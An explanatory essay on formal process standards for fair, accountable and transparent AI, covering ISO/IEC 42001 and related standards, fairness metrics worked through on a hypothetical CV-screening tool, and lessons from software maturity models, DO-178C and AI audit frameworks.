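# Formal process standards for fair, accountable and transparent AI

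## What a process standard is and what it would have to guarantee

A process standard is a published document that sets out how an organisation should do a piece of work, including who makes decisions, what they check, what they record and when they review it. Other standards specify how a finished product must perform. Manufacturers and software companies have followed process standards for decades, and since about 2020 standards bodies have written them for artificial intelligence, with fairness, accountability and transparency among the aims.

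Most of these documents come from a few bodies. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It often publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), under the prefix ISO/IEC. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that writes its own standards. All these bodies' standards are voluntary until a regulator or a customer requires them. In the United States, federal regulations often incorporate a standard by referring to it, according to *Fairness in machine learning*, an article from the Brookings Institution.

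People outside an organisation mostly care about the system it has built. A job applicant wants to know whether the software that sorted her CV treated her fairly, and a regulator wants to know whether it treated all applicants fairly. A process standard governs the organisation rather than the system itself. The central question about all such standards is how strongly good conduct by the organisation indicates that its software treats applicants fairly.

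### Organisations, life cycles and products

In standards, the "object of conformity assessment" is whatever has to meet the requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards, lists possible objects, including products, services, processes, sets of data, management systems and people. The choice matters because a certificate covers only that object.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation, or part of one, runs itself. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define a management system as the interacting elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. The best-known such standard is ISO 9001, on quality. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, every requirement in its 2015 edition is generic and applies to any organisation, whatever its size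 or products. A bakery and a maker of X-ray machines can both conform, but the standard doesn't define a good loaf or a sharp image. Each organisation has to settle that itself, or take it from its customers and the law. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same design to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. ISO describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system.

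A life-cycle standard sets tasks for each stage of a system's life, from the first statement of its purpose to its retirement. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 does this for software and ISO/IEC 5338 for AI. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) applies the approach to fairness. It splits the life of an AI system into seven layers, each with its own checks: purpose, data collection, data preparation, algorithm, training, independent audit and use. No standards body had adopted the proposal when it was written. At the purpose stage, the team has to explain which fairness technique suits the task and how it set its limits for acceptable bias. At the data stage, it has to establish whether the people who labelled the data understood what the labels were for. The proposal includes checks at every layer because bias can enter at any stage, and a team that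 measures only the finished model's outputs discovers the problem late, when repair costs more.

Product standards, unlike process standards, can be checked by testing the product itself. For example, a laboratory can test a circuit-breaker by sending a fault current through it, without interviewing the manufacturer's management. AI has few standards of this kind. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) cites IEEE 7001, which establishes measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and an Indian standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. It also lists ISO/IEC TS 4213, which provides methods for assessing the performance of machine-learning classifiers. Such methods are useful, but someone still has to decide what result counts as a pass.

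### "Shall" and "should"

In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation can ignore a recommendation and still conform. *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that ISO uses this distinction to classify its management-system standards (MSS). A Type A standard contains requirements, so an organisation can claim to conform to it if it has evidence. A Type B standard contains only guidance. Certification, a written statement by an independent body that an organisation meets the requirements, is possible only against a Type A standard, because guidance sets no requirements for the certifier to check.

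ISO lists its AI management-system standard as Type A and its guidance on societal concerns and ethical considerations in AI as Type B. The guidance is still in preparation, and if it is published as planned, no one will be able to get certified for following it.

ISO classifies a standard that mixes requirements with guidance as Type A. A certified company can truthfully quote a sentence about fairness from such a standard, but this can easily mislead outsiders if the sentence uses "should", because it is then a recommendation that the company didn't have to follow to conform.

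### Fairness, accountability and transparency in checkable form

Researchers have proposed more than twenty statistical criteria for fairness, and *Fairness in machine learning* reports no agreement on which one determines whether an algorithm is fair. Most compare how a system treats different groups, such as men and women or older and younger applicants. The article also describes procedural fairness, which concerns how decisions are made, including whether they rest on accurate information and whether the people affected can challenge decisions they think are wrong. A standard can set a numerical limit for group fairness, but procedural fairness fits better as a duty to provide something, such as an appeal channel in which a person replies within ten days.

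Agarwal and Agarwal observe that tolerance for bias varies with the application and the region, and they doubt that a single end-to-end process for assessing fairness is feasible. A committee can therefore set the fairness measure and its limit itself, for a narrow use, or require each organisation to choose its own and give reasons. The second option lets one standard serve both hospitals and banks, but it also lets an organisation pick a measure that its system already passes.

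Accountability is vaguer still. Agarwal and Nene's literature review found that researchers continue to argue over the concept and ask for clearer definitions. A modest working definition is enough for a standard: a named person answers for each decision about the system, and a record lets somebody else trace what that person decided and why. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an instrument of this sort, a matrix that assigns each stakeholder a level of responsibility at each stage of a system's life. The definition leaves out a good deal, including any obligation to put harm right. Kim and colleagues also remark that AI audits rarely achieve the accountability they aim for.

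Auditors can check a transparency requirement once its drafters specify who must be told what. For example, an auditor can check "The employer shall tell applicants, on the application page, that software will rank their CVs" by opening the page. "Be transparent about the tool" can't be checked this way because it specifies neither the audience nor the information.

### A CV-screening tool in numbers

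The group measures are easiest to see in a hypothetical example with invented figures. A tool reads CVs and selects applicants for interview. The example assumes that somebody knows for certain which applicants are qualified, although real employers do not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 15 |
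| Selection rate | 90 of 200 = 45% | 55 of 200 = 27.5% |
| True positive rate | 80 of 100 = 80% | 40 of 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 100 = 10% | 15 of 150 = 10% |
| Precision | 80 of 90 = 89% | 40 of 55 = 73% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the tool selects. Demographic parity requires this share to be the same for every group, but here it differs by 17.5 percentage points. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Equality of opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same across groups, and the stricter criterion of equalised odds requires both rates to be the same. The tool satisfies both criteria exactly, and a qualified applicant from either group has a four-in-five chance of being selected. Precision is the share of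 selected people who are qualified, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. The tool fails this criterion because 27% of the people it selects from Group B are unqualified, compared with 11% from the other group.

So a defender of the tool and a critic can both cite correct figures. More careful engineering would not end the argument, because no imperfect tool can meet all of these criteria at once when the groups differ in their share of qualified applicants, as they do here. Overall accuracy, the figure developers most often quote, would have hidden the dispute. The tool judges 85% of Group A and 87.5% of Group B correctly, so on accuracy alone it seems to treat Group B slightly better, even though that group gets far fewer interviews.

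The measures also differ in what an employer has to know to calculate them. The selection rate requires only a list of applicants and a list of those selected. Precision requires knowing whether the selected applicants are suitable, which interviews may partly reveal. The true and false positive rates require knowing this about every applicant, including those the employer rejected without meeting. A standard that relies on these two rates has to specify where that information comes from.

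### Rewriting "ensure fairness"

"The organisation shall ensure fairness" has the right verb and still leaves an auditor with nothing to do. An auditable requirement needs a named actor, an action, a record and a criterion for judging the result. For the CV-screening tool it might read:

> Before each release, the product owner shall measure the tool's true positive rate for every group named in the fairness plan, using at least 400 past applications that recruiters have judged by hand, and shall file the results in the release record. The product owner shall not approve the release if any two groups' rates differ by more than five percentage points.

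The actor is the product owner, the action is the measurement, the record is the filed result and the criterion is the five-point limit. ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it against set criteria. Here the auditor asks for the release record, looks for the rates and compares the gap between them with the limit. If the record is missing, or shows an eight-point gap and an approval signed the same day, the auditor reports a nonconformity, which means the organisation has not fulfilled the requirement.

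The wording does not specify who does the checking, which is good drafting practice. *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft ISO/IEC guide to writing standards, advises keeping the requirements for an object separate from the rules for demonstrating that the object meets them. The company itself, a customer or an independent body can then use the same text. The draft allows a standard to include test methods where they are necessary for repeatable results, but in a separate section, so the rule about 400 applications would ideally go in its own clause.

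Most of the work is in turning a principle such as fairness into a requirement that can be checked. Agarwal and Nene divide this process into five layers: a law requires fairness, a standard specifies it, a standardised procedure sets out how to assess it, tools and metrics measure it, and a certification system confirms the result. They applied the scheme to fairness and to AI incident reporting, and the gaps they found included a lack of standardised assessment procedures. Without such procedures, two auditors can correctly apply the same requirement yet measure different things.

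The example is uncomfortable because the choice of measure decides whether the tool is released, even though the tool and everyone's diligence stay the same. The gap between Groups A and B is zero when measured by true positive rate, so the release goes ahead. If the measure is selection rate, the gap is 17.5 points and the product owner has to stop the release.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A company that conforms to a process standard might be offering any of three guarantees. A procedural guarantee means that people followed the prescribed procedure. An evidential guarantee means that there are records that let someone else judge whether they did. A behavioural guarantee means that the system treats people as the standard's users want it to.

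The procedural and evidential guarantees are usually met together, but either can fail without the other. A product owner might run the test properly but lose the file that proves it, or copy last year's figures into this year's form without running the test at all. Auditors look for verifiable evidence because records can be false in this way, but they have limited time and generally examine a sample of the available information, as ISO's auditing guidelines acknowledge.

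Neither of them implies a behavioural guarantee, partly as a matter of logic. Conformity means fulfilling a requirement, so if the requirement is to measure the true positive rates and file them, an organisation can conform however bad the rates are. ISO's vocabulary reflects this by defining a process as activities that use inputs to deliver an *intended* result, and effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. An organisation whose plan never mentions rejected applicants can be fully effective in this sense while its software treats them badly.

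A standard can also require a particular outcome, as the five-point limit does. This helps considerably, because the result must then be acceptable as well as measured. But the measured gap is an imperfect guide to the tool's behaviour. The rates depend on recruiters' judgements of who is qualified, so if the recruiters undervalue Group B's experience, a tool that reproduces their prejudice will score well. The sample is also small. Group B has only 50 qualified applicants, and with both true positive rates at 80%, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 14 percentage points. The real gap could be ten points even if the measured gap is zero, and 400 applications are too few to test a five-point limit reliably. Machine-learning systems also often keep adapting as they take in new data, and *Fairness in machine learning* notes that people therefore often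 have to re-check a system against the criteria it satisfied at design.

The evidence that good process even tends to produce good behaviour is thin. Kim and colleagues' framework for outside assessors covers both a provider's governance and quality management, which process audits examine, and the properties of the system itself, which technology-oriented audits examine. They tried the framework on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts. They report early signs that it brings real problems to light, but they do not claim that better process caused better results in either place. They treat the influence of design and governance on a system's later behaviour as a widely accepted premise, and say that rigorous proof would take long-running studies across many domains. They describe process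 and outcome as giving "complementary but incomplete signals".

"Complementary" matters as much as "incomplete". An outcome test covers only the groups its designers thought to name and the applications they happened to sample. If the CV-screening tool mistreats applicants who took five years out to care for a parent, a table comparing Groups A and B will not show it. Somebody has to receive the complaints, notice the pattern and have the authority to stop the tool. A process standard can require an organisation to have such a person.

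## What AI took over from earlier software process standards

There is little evidence that good process produces good behaviour in AI, but researchers have been collecting such evidence on conventional software since the 1990s. They had an advantage over people who study fairness, because almost everybody agrees that a program has a defect when it crashes or miscalculates an invoice, and researchers can count defects.

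### Maturity levels and defects

Much of this research concerns the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 1990. The CMM grades an organisation from 1 to 5. Under ISO 9001, the quality standard that later became the template for AI management systems, an organisation either conforms or does not.

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) summarises the levels. At level 1 an organisation may have processes, but its teams don't use them uniformly. At level 2 teams use them uniformly, but with little training and few written standards. Level 3 adds defined standards and compulsory training, level 4 adds measurement, and level 5 adds continuous improvement. To reach a level, an organisation must satisfy most of that level's "key process areas". Peer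 review, for instance, belongs to level 3, and defect prevention, which includes searching for root causes, belongs to level 5.

*How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compares about 34 projects in the company's Government Electronics Division. It counts defects per million lines of code, after converting the code to a common unit so that different programming languages can be compared.

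| CMM level | Projects | Defects per million lines | Productivity (level 2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | not given | not given |
| 2 | 9 | 890 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | 2.8 |

The defect rate at level 5 was a seventh of the rate at level 2. Productivity dipped at level 3, which Diaz and Sligo attributed to staff having to learn too many new procedures at once.

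Maturity is only one possible cause of this pattern, because nobody assigned projects to levels at random. Each project scored its own practices from 1 to 10 every quarter, and many projects were still unfinished. The division prepared its new projects to start at level 5 and found old ones very hard to change, so the high-maturity projects probably also had newer tools, such as automatic code generators. Motorola was also running separate campaigns on quality and speed, and Diaz and Sligo say that the CMM doesn't deserve all the credit.

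The Motorola figures count a problem as a defect only if it escaped the phase of work in which it arose. Peer review therefore lowers the count by catching problems within that phase, which saves money but doesn't mean that the engineers made fewer mistakes.

A stronger research design follows one organisation as it changes. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 products from a single large IT firm and found that higher process maturity was associated with higher quality. The extra process took effort, but better quality saved more effort than that. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), a conference version of the study, found that a 1% gain in quality cut development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%, after allowing for differences in size and in the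 clarity of requirements. It also reports that defect rates fell significantly as maturity rose, with each round of process improvement helping less than the one before.

Studying one firm removes differences between firms but not the effects of time. The work ran from 1984 to 1996, and over those twelve years the firm would also have gained experience of the system it was building. The results also don't show what would happen at a firm that adopted the CMM only because a customer insisted. Agrawal and Chari studied four organisations, but all 37 projects they analysed were at level 5, so the data can't show how level 5 compares with lower levels. In an early review chapter, Goldenson, of the institute behind the CMM, and colleagues judged the evidence supportive. That judgement is fair about the direction of the effect, but much less so about its size.

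The 2011 study has the finding most relevant to AI. It covers 7,545 defects in 7.7 million lines of code, which one firm wrote over twenty years while rising from maturity level 1 to level 5. Outside teams assessed the firm's maturity, and both the developer and the customer rated the clarity of each project's requirements before work began. A defect counted as severe if the system crashed or a business-critical function failed. When requirements were clear, the severe share of defects found before delivery fell from 64% at level 1 to 47% at level 5. When requirements were ambiguous, it hardly changed. Among defects that users found after delivery, the severe share fell with maturity whether or not the requirements were clear. Still, "ensure fairness" is a very ambiguous requirement, and the result before delivery is a reason to doubt that a mature process can make up for that.

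### DO-178C and the severity of failure

Aviation has a stricter regime. Manufacturers normally use DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011, to get flight software approved. Before they apply it, a separate safety assessment works out the worst effect that a fault in each piece of software could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, from A to E. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives these figures:

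| Level | Worst effect of failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives met with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | – | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | – | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must show, and "with independence" means that someone outside the development team checks it. Other counts of the independent objectives are three lower at each level from A to D, but they rise in the same way.

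*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reconstructed the argument behind these lists. At Level D, the developer has to show that the software's high-level requirements correctly refine the requirements for the aircraft system, and that the finished code satisfies them. Level C adds detailed low-level requirements and tests that exercise every statement in the code. Level B adds tests of every decision and requires independent checks on, for example, whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements. Everything Level A adds is meant to increase confidence in claims the developer has already made.

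*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains the arithmetic behind the target of one failure in a billion hours. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they log about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic ways to fail, there are 100 possible failures per aircraft. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each one keeps the expected number of failures over the fleet's life to about one.

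Yet the objectives in the standard concern correctness, and none of them measures a failure rate. Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness can make failures rarer. His answer uses the probability that the software is perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software adds nothing to the risk, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

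Meeting more objectives lowers the first factor, and the extensive testing of complete aircraft is evidence that the second is low. Rushby roughly guesses 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for Level A software. Their product, 10⁻⁷, is a hundred times worse than the target. He was writing about the previous edition, DO-178B, which differs little from DO-178C. He concludes that the approach "seems to work rather well", but that nobody knows exactly how well or why.

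### Whether a specification makes the difference

One possible reason is that flight software has a specification. If a requirement states the altitude at which a warning must sound, a tester can check whether it sounds at that altitude. Fairness has no agreed specification, so on this view equally diligent testers would have nothing to test against.

Holloway and Graydon's analysis partly supports this. Most of the main objectives in DO-178C involve checking something against a requirement. But they also point out that correct software is safe only if the requirements already include everything that safety demands, and the standard leaves that to the separate safety assessment. A developer can therefore follow DO-178C and correctly implement bad requirements. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors.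 He also wrote, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. In those crashes, a flight-control function worked as specified but repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

Having a specification therefore doesn't fully explain aviation's record, and fairness can have one too. The five-point limit in the CV-screening example is a specification, and a process like DO-178C's could be used to check whether a tool meets it. The larger difference is that manufacturers, regulators and passengers all count a crash as a failure, and nobody overlooks one. Investigators can therefore work back from the crash to the faulty requirement, and the industry can correct its standards. In hiring, a qualified applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects may never find out, and people disagree about whether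 a lower selection rate for one group is a wrong in itself.

Rushby also credits the industry's few, experienced companies, slow technical change and thorough accident investigations, none of which AI developers can count on.

DO-178C depends on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement through the design and into the code. A trained model consists largely of numerical weights. Even if people agree on a fairness rule, such as a five-point limit, engineers can't normally identify the weights that implement it, so they have to test the model's outputs instead.

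Copying aviation's objectives into AI would also be risky because, as Holloway and Graydon found, DO-178C often doesn't explain why a set of objectives is sufficient. The people who wrote it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but disagreed about why. Rushby shows that one demanding test objective at Level A, apparently meant to make testing thorough, also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run. A committee that borrowed the objective only to make testing thorough could easily lose the other two benefits.

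### Three new processes in ISO/IEC 5338

ISO/IEC 5338, published in 2023, takes the general life-cycle processes for systems and software and fits them to AI. It keeps some unchanged, modifies others and adds three that are specific to AI:

- Knowledge acquisition means gathering what the developers need to know about the field in which the system will work. For a CV-screening tool, they might ask recruiters how they recognise a qualified applicant.
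- AI data engineering covers obtaining, labelling and preparing the data.
- Continuous validation means checking, once the system is in use, that the model still performs acceptably as the data it receives changes.

Continuous validation is the clearest departure from aviation practice. Flight software stays the same between approvals, whereas a CV-screening tool can get worse even if nobody changes it, because different people start applying. The new processes give an organisation chances to find unfairness, but it could carry out all three and validate only overall accuracy.

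### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), written mostly by Google researchers three years before ISO/IEC 5338 appeared, borrowed more directly from older industries. It proposed an audit that a company's own staff would carry out before launching a product, whereas outside audits tended to come after release, when a system had already affected its users. The audit used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a methodical search for the ways a design could fail, which came from aerospace and other engineering fields. It also used the design history file, a record of how a product was developed, which came from the medical device industry. Because there were no formal standards, the auditors were to judge each product against the company's own declared AI principles.

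The example used to explain the method is an invented consultancy, Company X, with two invented clients. One client wanted a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths, and the other wanted a tool to screen for child abuse.

During scoping, the product team supplied a requirements document and a statement of its ethical objectives. The auditors wrote a social impact assessment and an ethical review of the intended use, drawing on independent experts and people from marginalised groups. The photo booth seemed to risk little more than annoying or excluding some customers, while a poor abuse-screening model could lead to a child's death or the separation of a family.

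In the mapping stage, the auditors recorded who had worked on the system and how they had built it, reviewed the existing design records and interviewed the engineers. They also began the FMEA, and the smile detector started to look less harmless because it was likely to fail more often for autistic people and for people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

**Artifact collection.** The auditors used a checklist to gather the documents that the product team should already have produced. These included a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. If a document was missing, the auditors could write it themselves or require the team to do so. The smile detector's datasheet showed that about 78% of the faces in its data belonged to people aged 45 or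 under.

The auditors did most of their work on the system itself during the testing stage, when they tried to provoke the failures that the FMEA had identified. They gave the smile detector confusing images, and they gave the abuse-screening tool varied user profiles to see whether it had learned biased associations with race or social class. A risk chart then combined the likelihood of each failure with its severity. In the example, the smile detector performed worse for some under-represented groups, which conflicted with Company X's principle of justice and non-discrimination.

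In the reflection stage, the auditors compared the results with the principles and worked with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They also compiled a design history file and a summary report. Company X could approve the smile detector after retraining it on more diverse faces, making the automatic trigger opt-in and telling users how it protected their data. It might have to delay or cancel the abuse-screening tool.

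Both cases are invented, so they show how the documents fit together but provide no evidence that the audit finds real problems. The framework also has no pass mark, so Company X's auditors could measure and document a gap between groups but couldn't use the framework to determine whether it was too large. Raji and colleagues expected engineers to ask how close to parity a classifier has to be, but had no figure to give them. They noted that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and suggested that similar thresholds could be developed for ethics. They also argued that a choice between more false positives and more false negatives depends on values, which the organisation has to state.

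### Auditors who work for the developer

The main advantage of an internal audit is that a company's own auditors can examine a model's training data and intermediate versions, and can question the engineers who made the decisions. Outside auditors often see only the model's outputs.

But internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that this makes independence difficult and warned that an audit could become reputation management. The framework doesn't cover the choice of which systems to audit, so a company can leave out its most troublesome product. The findings go mainly to people inside the company, whose leaders decide what to do about them. The company's own principles also set the standard, so the audit is easy to pass if they are vague.

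Aviation relies on insiders too. The FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' own engineers. Rushby admits that this can look like the "fox guarding the henhouse", but notes in its defense that these engineers may know the system far better than an outsider would. The FAA also has to approve each engineer and can refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas Company X's auditors have no regulator backing them. Raji and colleagues described internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks, and hoped that outside auditors would use the documents.

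### Evaluating process and outcomes together

Later researchers kept the idea of following a system from start to finish, but some gave the job to auditors outside the company. Kim and colleagues designed their 2026 framework for third-party auditors to reduce conflicts of interest. They also drew on work by Birhane and colleagues, who had partly blamed the weak results of AI audits on too much attention to model outputs, from which auditors learn little about the organisation that produced them.

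Kim and colleagues argue that few evaluations examine both how a system is built and its outcomes. They cite Mökander, who observed that research on auditing companies' governance and research on auditing the technology were both flourishing, with little dialogue between them. Kim and colleagues call their own approach "assurance", a term from accounting. As they use the terms, an accounting audit checks whether a business's records are accurate, while assurance also examines how the business produces them. They want assessors to provide this assurance throughout a system's development and recommend improvements as they go.

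Kim and colleagues' framework makes the ideas of Raji and colleagues easier to use. It provides a template for the final report and interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities its system affects. Assessors use its "maturity matrix" to compare each stage of the work with best practice. The name recalls the CMM, whose levels grade only the process, but this matrix also covers the quality of the results. Kim and colleagues tried their materials on two real systems, whereas Raji and colleagues used invented clients. The trials suggested that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

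Kim and colleagues count such a method as effective only if someone has established that using it causes the desired effect, such as finding a system's problems. That will probably be hard, since CMM researchers had thousands of defects to work with and still couldn't fully separate the effect of maturity from that of other changes at the same time. A similar study of fairness would need many systems, built under better and worse processes, and researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a defect.

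## ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI

Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides what counts as a defect in its own AI. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and other standards bodies have adopted the text unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is the Indian edition. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved the text in March 2026, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023).

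The requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10, a structure the standard shares with ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes them as a repeating Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. The organisation works out its situation, aims and risks (Clauses 4 to 6), provides people and resources (Clause 7), does the work (Clause 8), checks it (Clause 9) and corrects what went wrong (Clause 10).

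An invented employer, Alder, can show how the cycle works. Alder has built the CV-screening tool from the earlier example to use in its own recruitment. The tool selects 45% of applicants in Group A and 27.5% in Group B, but it selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group.

### Context, leadership and objectives

Under Clause 4, Alder works out what affects its management of AI, such as discrimination law, its contracts and the purpose of the tool. It also identifies the relevant "interested parties", which include anyone its decisions can affect, such as rejected applicants. Alder has to determine what these parties require and which of those requirements its management system will address. For example, it can decide not to address a campaign group's request for equal selection rates.

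This clause produces a written record of the management system's scope. Alder could include its recruitment department and leave out the software that monitors its warehouse staff, so anyone relying on Alder's conformity should read the scope first.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. Alder's policy adds that its software must not put qualified applicants from any group at a disadvantage, though the clause does not require this. Top management must also assign responsibility for making sure that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance.

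Alder then turns the policy into objectives under Clause 6. Objectives must be consistent with the policy and measurable "if practicable". For each one, the organisation must determine what it will do, who is responsible, when the work will be complete and how it will evaluate the results. Alder's objective is to keep the tool's true positive rates for different groups within five percentage points of each other. The product owner is responsible and tests the rates every quarter. The written objective serves as the record, and Alder would be wise to file the plan with it. An employer could also satisfy this part of the standard if its only objective were to halve the time recruiters spend reading CVs.

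### Risk assessment

The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", where an effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, good or bad. Before assessing any risks, Alder has to set risk criteria, which distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard supplies none, so Alder decides that a gap of up to five points in true positive rates is acceptable, that a gap of five to ten points needs treatment, and that it will stop the tool if the gap is larger.

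In the assessment, Alder identifies, analyses and evaluates risks. One risk is that recruiters used to undervalue Group B's experience and that the tool learned to do the same from their decisions. To analyse this risk, Alder has to assess the consequences for itself, individuals and society, then the realistic likelihood, and use both to determine the level of risk. Qualified people would lose interviews, and Alder would lose good staff and might face a lawsuit. To estimate the likelihood, Alder has a second set of recruiters judge a sample of old CVs without seeing the first verdicts. Measured against the new judgements, the tool's true positive rates differ by seven points. To evaluate the risk, Alder compares this figure with its criteria, finds that the risk needs treatment and gives it a priority. Alder records the result of the assessment and a description of the process.

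The process must be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable" results when Alder repeats it. Alder can then compare this year's assessment with last year's, but not necessarily with another employer's, because the other employer can use different criteria and a different method. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses a risk analysis of a résumé-screening application to explore the implications of the analyst's choices. Clause 6 leaves most such choices to the organisation.

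Another weakness is that the clause defines the risks an organisation must identify as those that help or hinder its AI objectives. Alder has a fairness objective, so biased training data clearly qualifies there. At the employer that only wants to save recruiters' time, the same bias might not hinder any objective, so this step alone might not reveal it.

Notes in the standard refer to ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document on managing AI risk. Dhiman describes it as an adaptation of ISO 31000, which provides the general vocabulary of risk management. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025) explains that AI needed its own version because, although it shares some problems with conventional software, such as security flaws, it also learns from data, makes decisions by itself and interacts with the real world. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists eleven possible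 objectives and seven sources of risk, on which ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detail. Two of these sources matter to Alder: the quality of the data used for machine learning and the level of automation, which here means whether a recruiter ever looks at the CVs the tool rejects. The guidance can help Alder find and rate such risks, but Alder still decides how much risk to accept.

### Impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42005

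The impact assessment partly makes up for the weakness in the search for risks. Clause 6 requires the organisation to determine how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. This duty does not depend on the organisation's objectives, so even the employer that only wants to save time must examine what its tool could do to applicants. Dhiman describes the duty as applying where a system has a high potential impact. Clause 6 contains no such limit, although the guidance in the annexes lets an organisation define when an assessment is needed.

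Clause 6 covers impact assessment in less than a page. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, devotes 39 pages to it. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible, where to set thresholds for sensitive uses, who approves the result and how to review it. It also covers what to document. Alder would describe the tool and its intended and unintended uses, the data, the model, where and in which languages the tool works, the people it affects, the benefits and harms, the likely failures and misuses, and the measures Alder is taking. Under unintended uses, Alder might write that managers could start using the tool to choose whom to promote. Under languages, it might notice that the tool's data includes few CVs by people writing in a second language. The standard also has a taxonomy of harms and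 benefits and a template for the assessment.

ISO/IEC's final draft (2025) of the document gives detailed advice on timing. An organisation should consider a new assessment when there are changes to the intended use, the data, the system's performance, the law or the locations where it operates, and should complete it before making the change. It can also use triage, in which a brief assessment determines whether a system is "high-risk" and needs a full one, but it should then record its definition of high-risk. Triage is a sensible way for Alder to avoid writing a long report about a tool that formats job adverts, but a convenient definition could also exempt the CV-screening tool from a full assessment.

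An organisation can't be certified against ISO/IEC 42005 because it is guidance, written with "should". Its introduction assigns conformity assessment to ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can therefore report a nonconformity if Alder has no impact assessment, but not if it has ignored the ISO/IEC 42005 template. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 also defines an impact assessment more weakly, as a process in which an organisation "considered" the impacts. In ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation also has to evaluate and address them.

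Organisations will probably neglect the voluntary part. According to *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, an article from the British technology trade body techUK, such assessments are hard to tie to commercial need, and profit-seeking organisations often misunderstand and fear human rights.

### Risk treatment and the statement of applicability

After the two assessments, Alder chooses treatment options for each risk it can't accept and determines the controls, or specific measures, needed to carry them out. It then has to compare its list with the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it hasn't left out a necessary one.

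| Area of Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data used for the system |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess potential impacts on individuals and groups |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Specify criteria for verification and validation |
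| Data | 5 | Set data-quality requirements and ensure the data meet them |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report adverse impacts |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Ensure use matches the intended use |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Allocate responsibilities among partners and suppliers |

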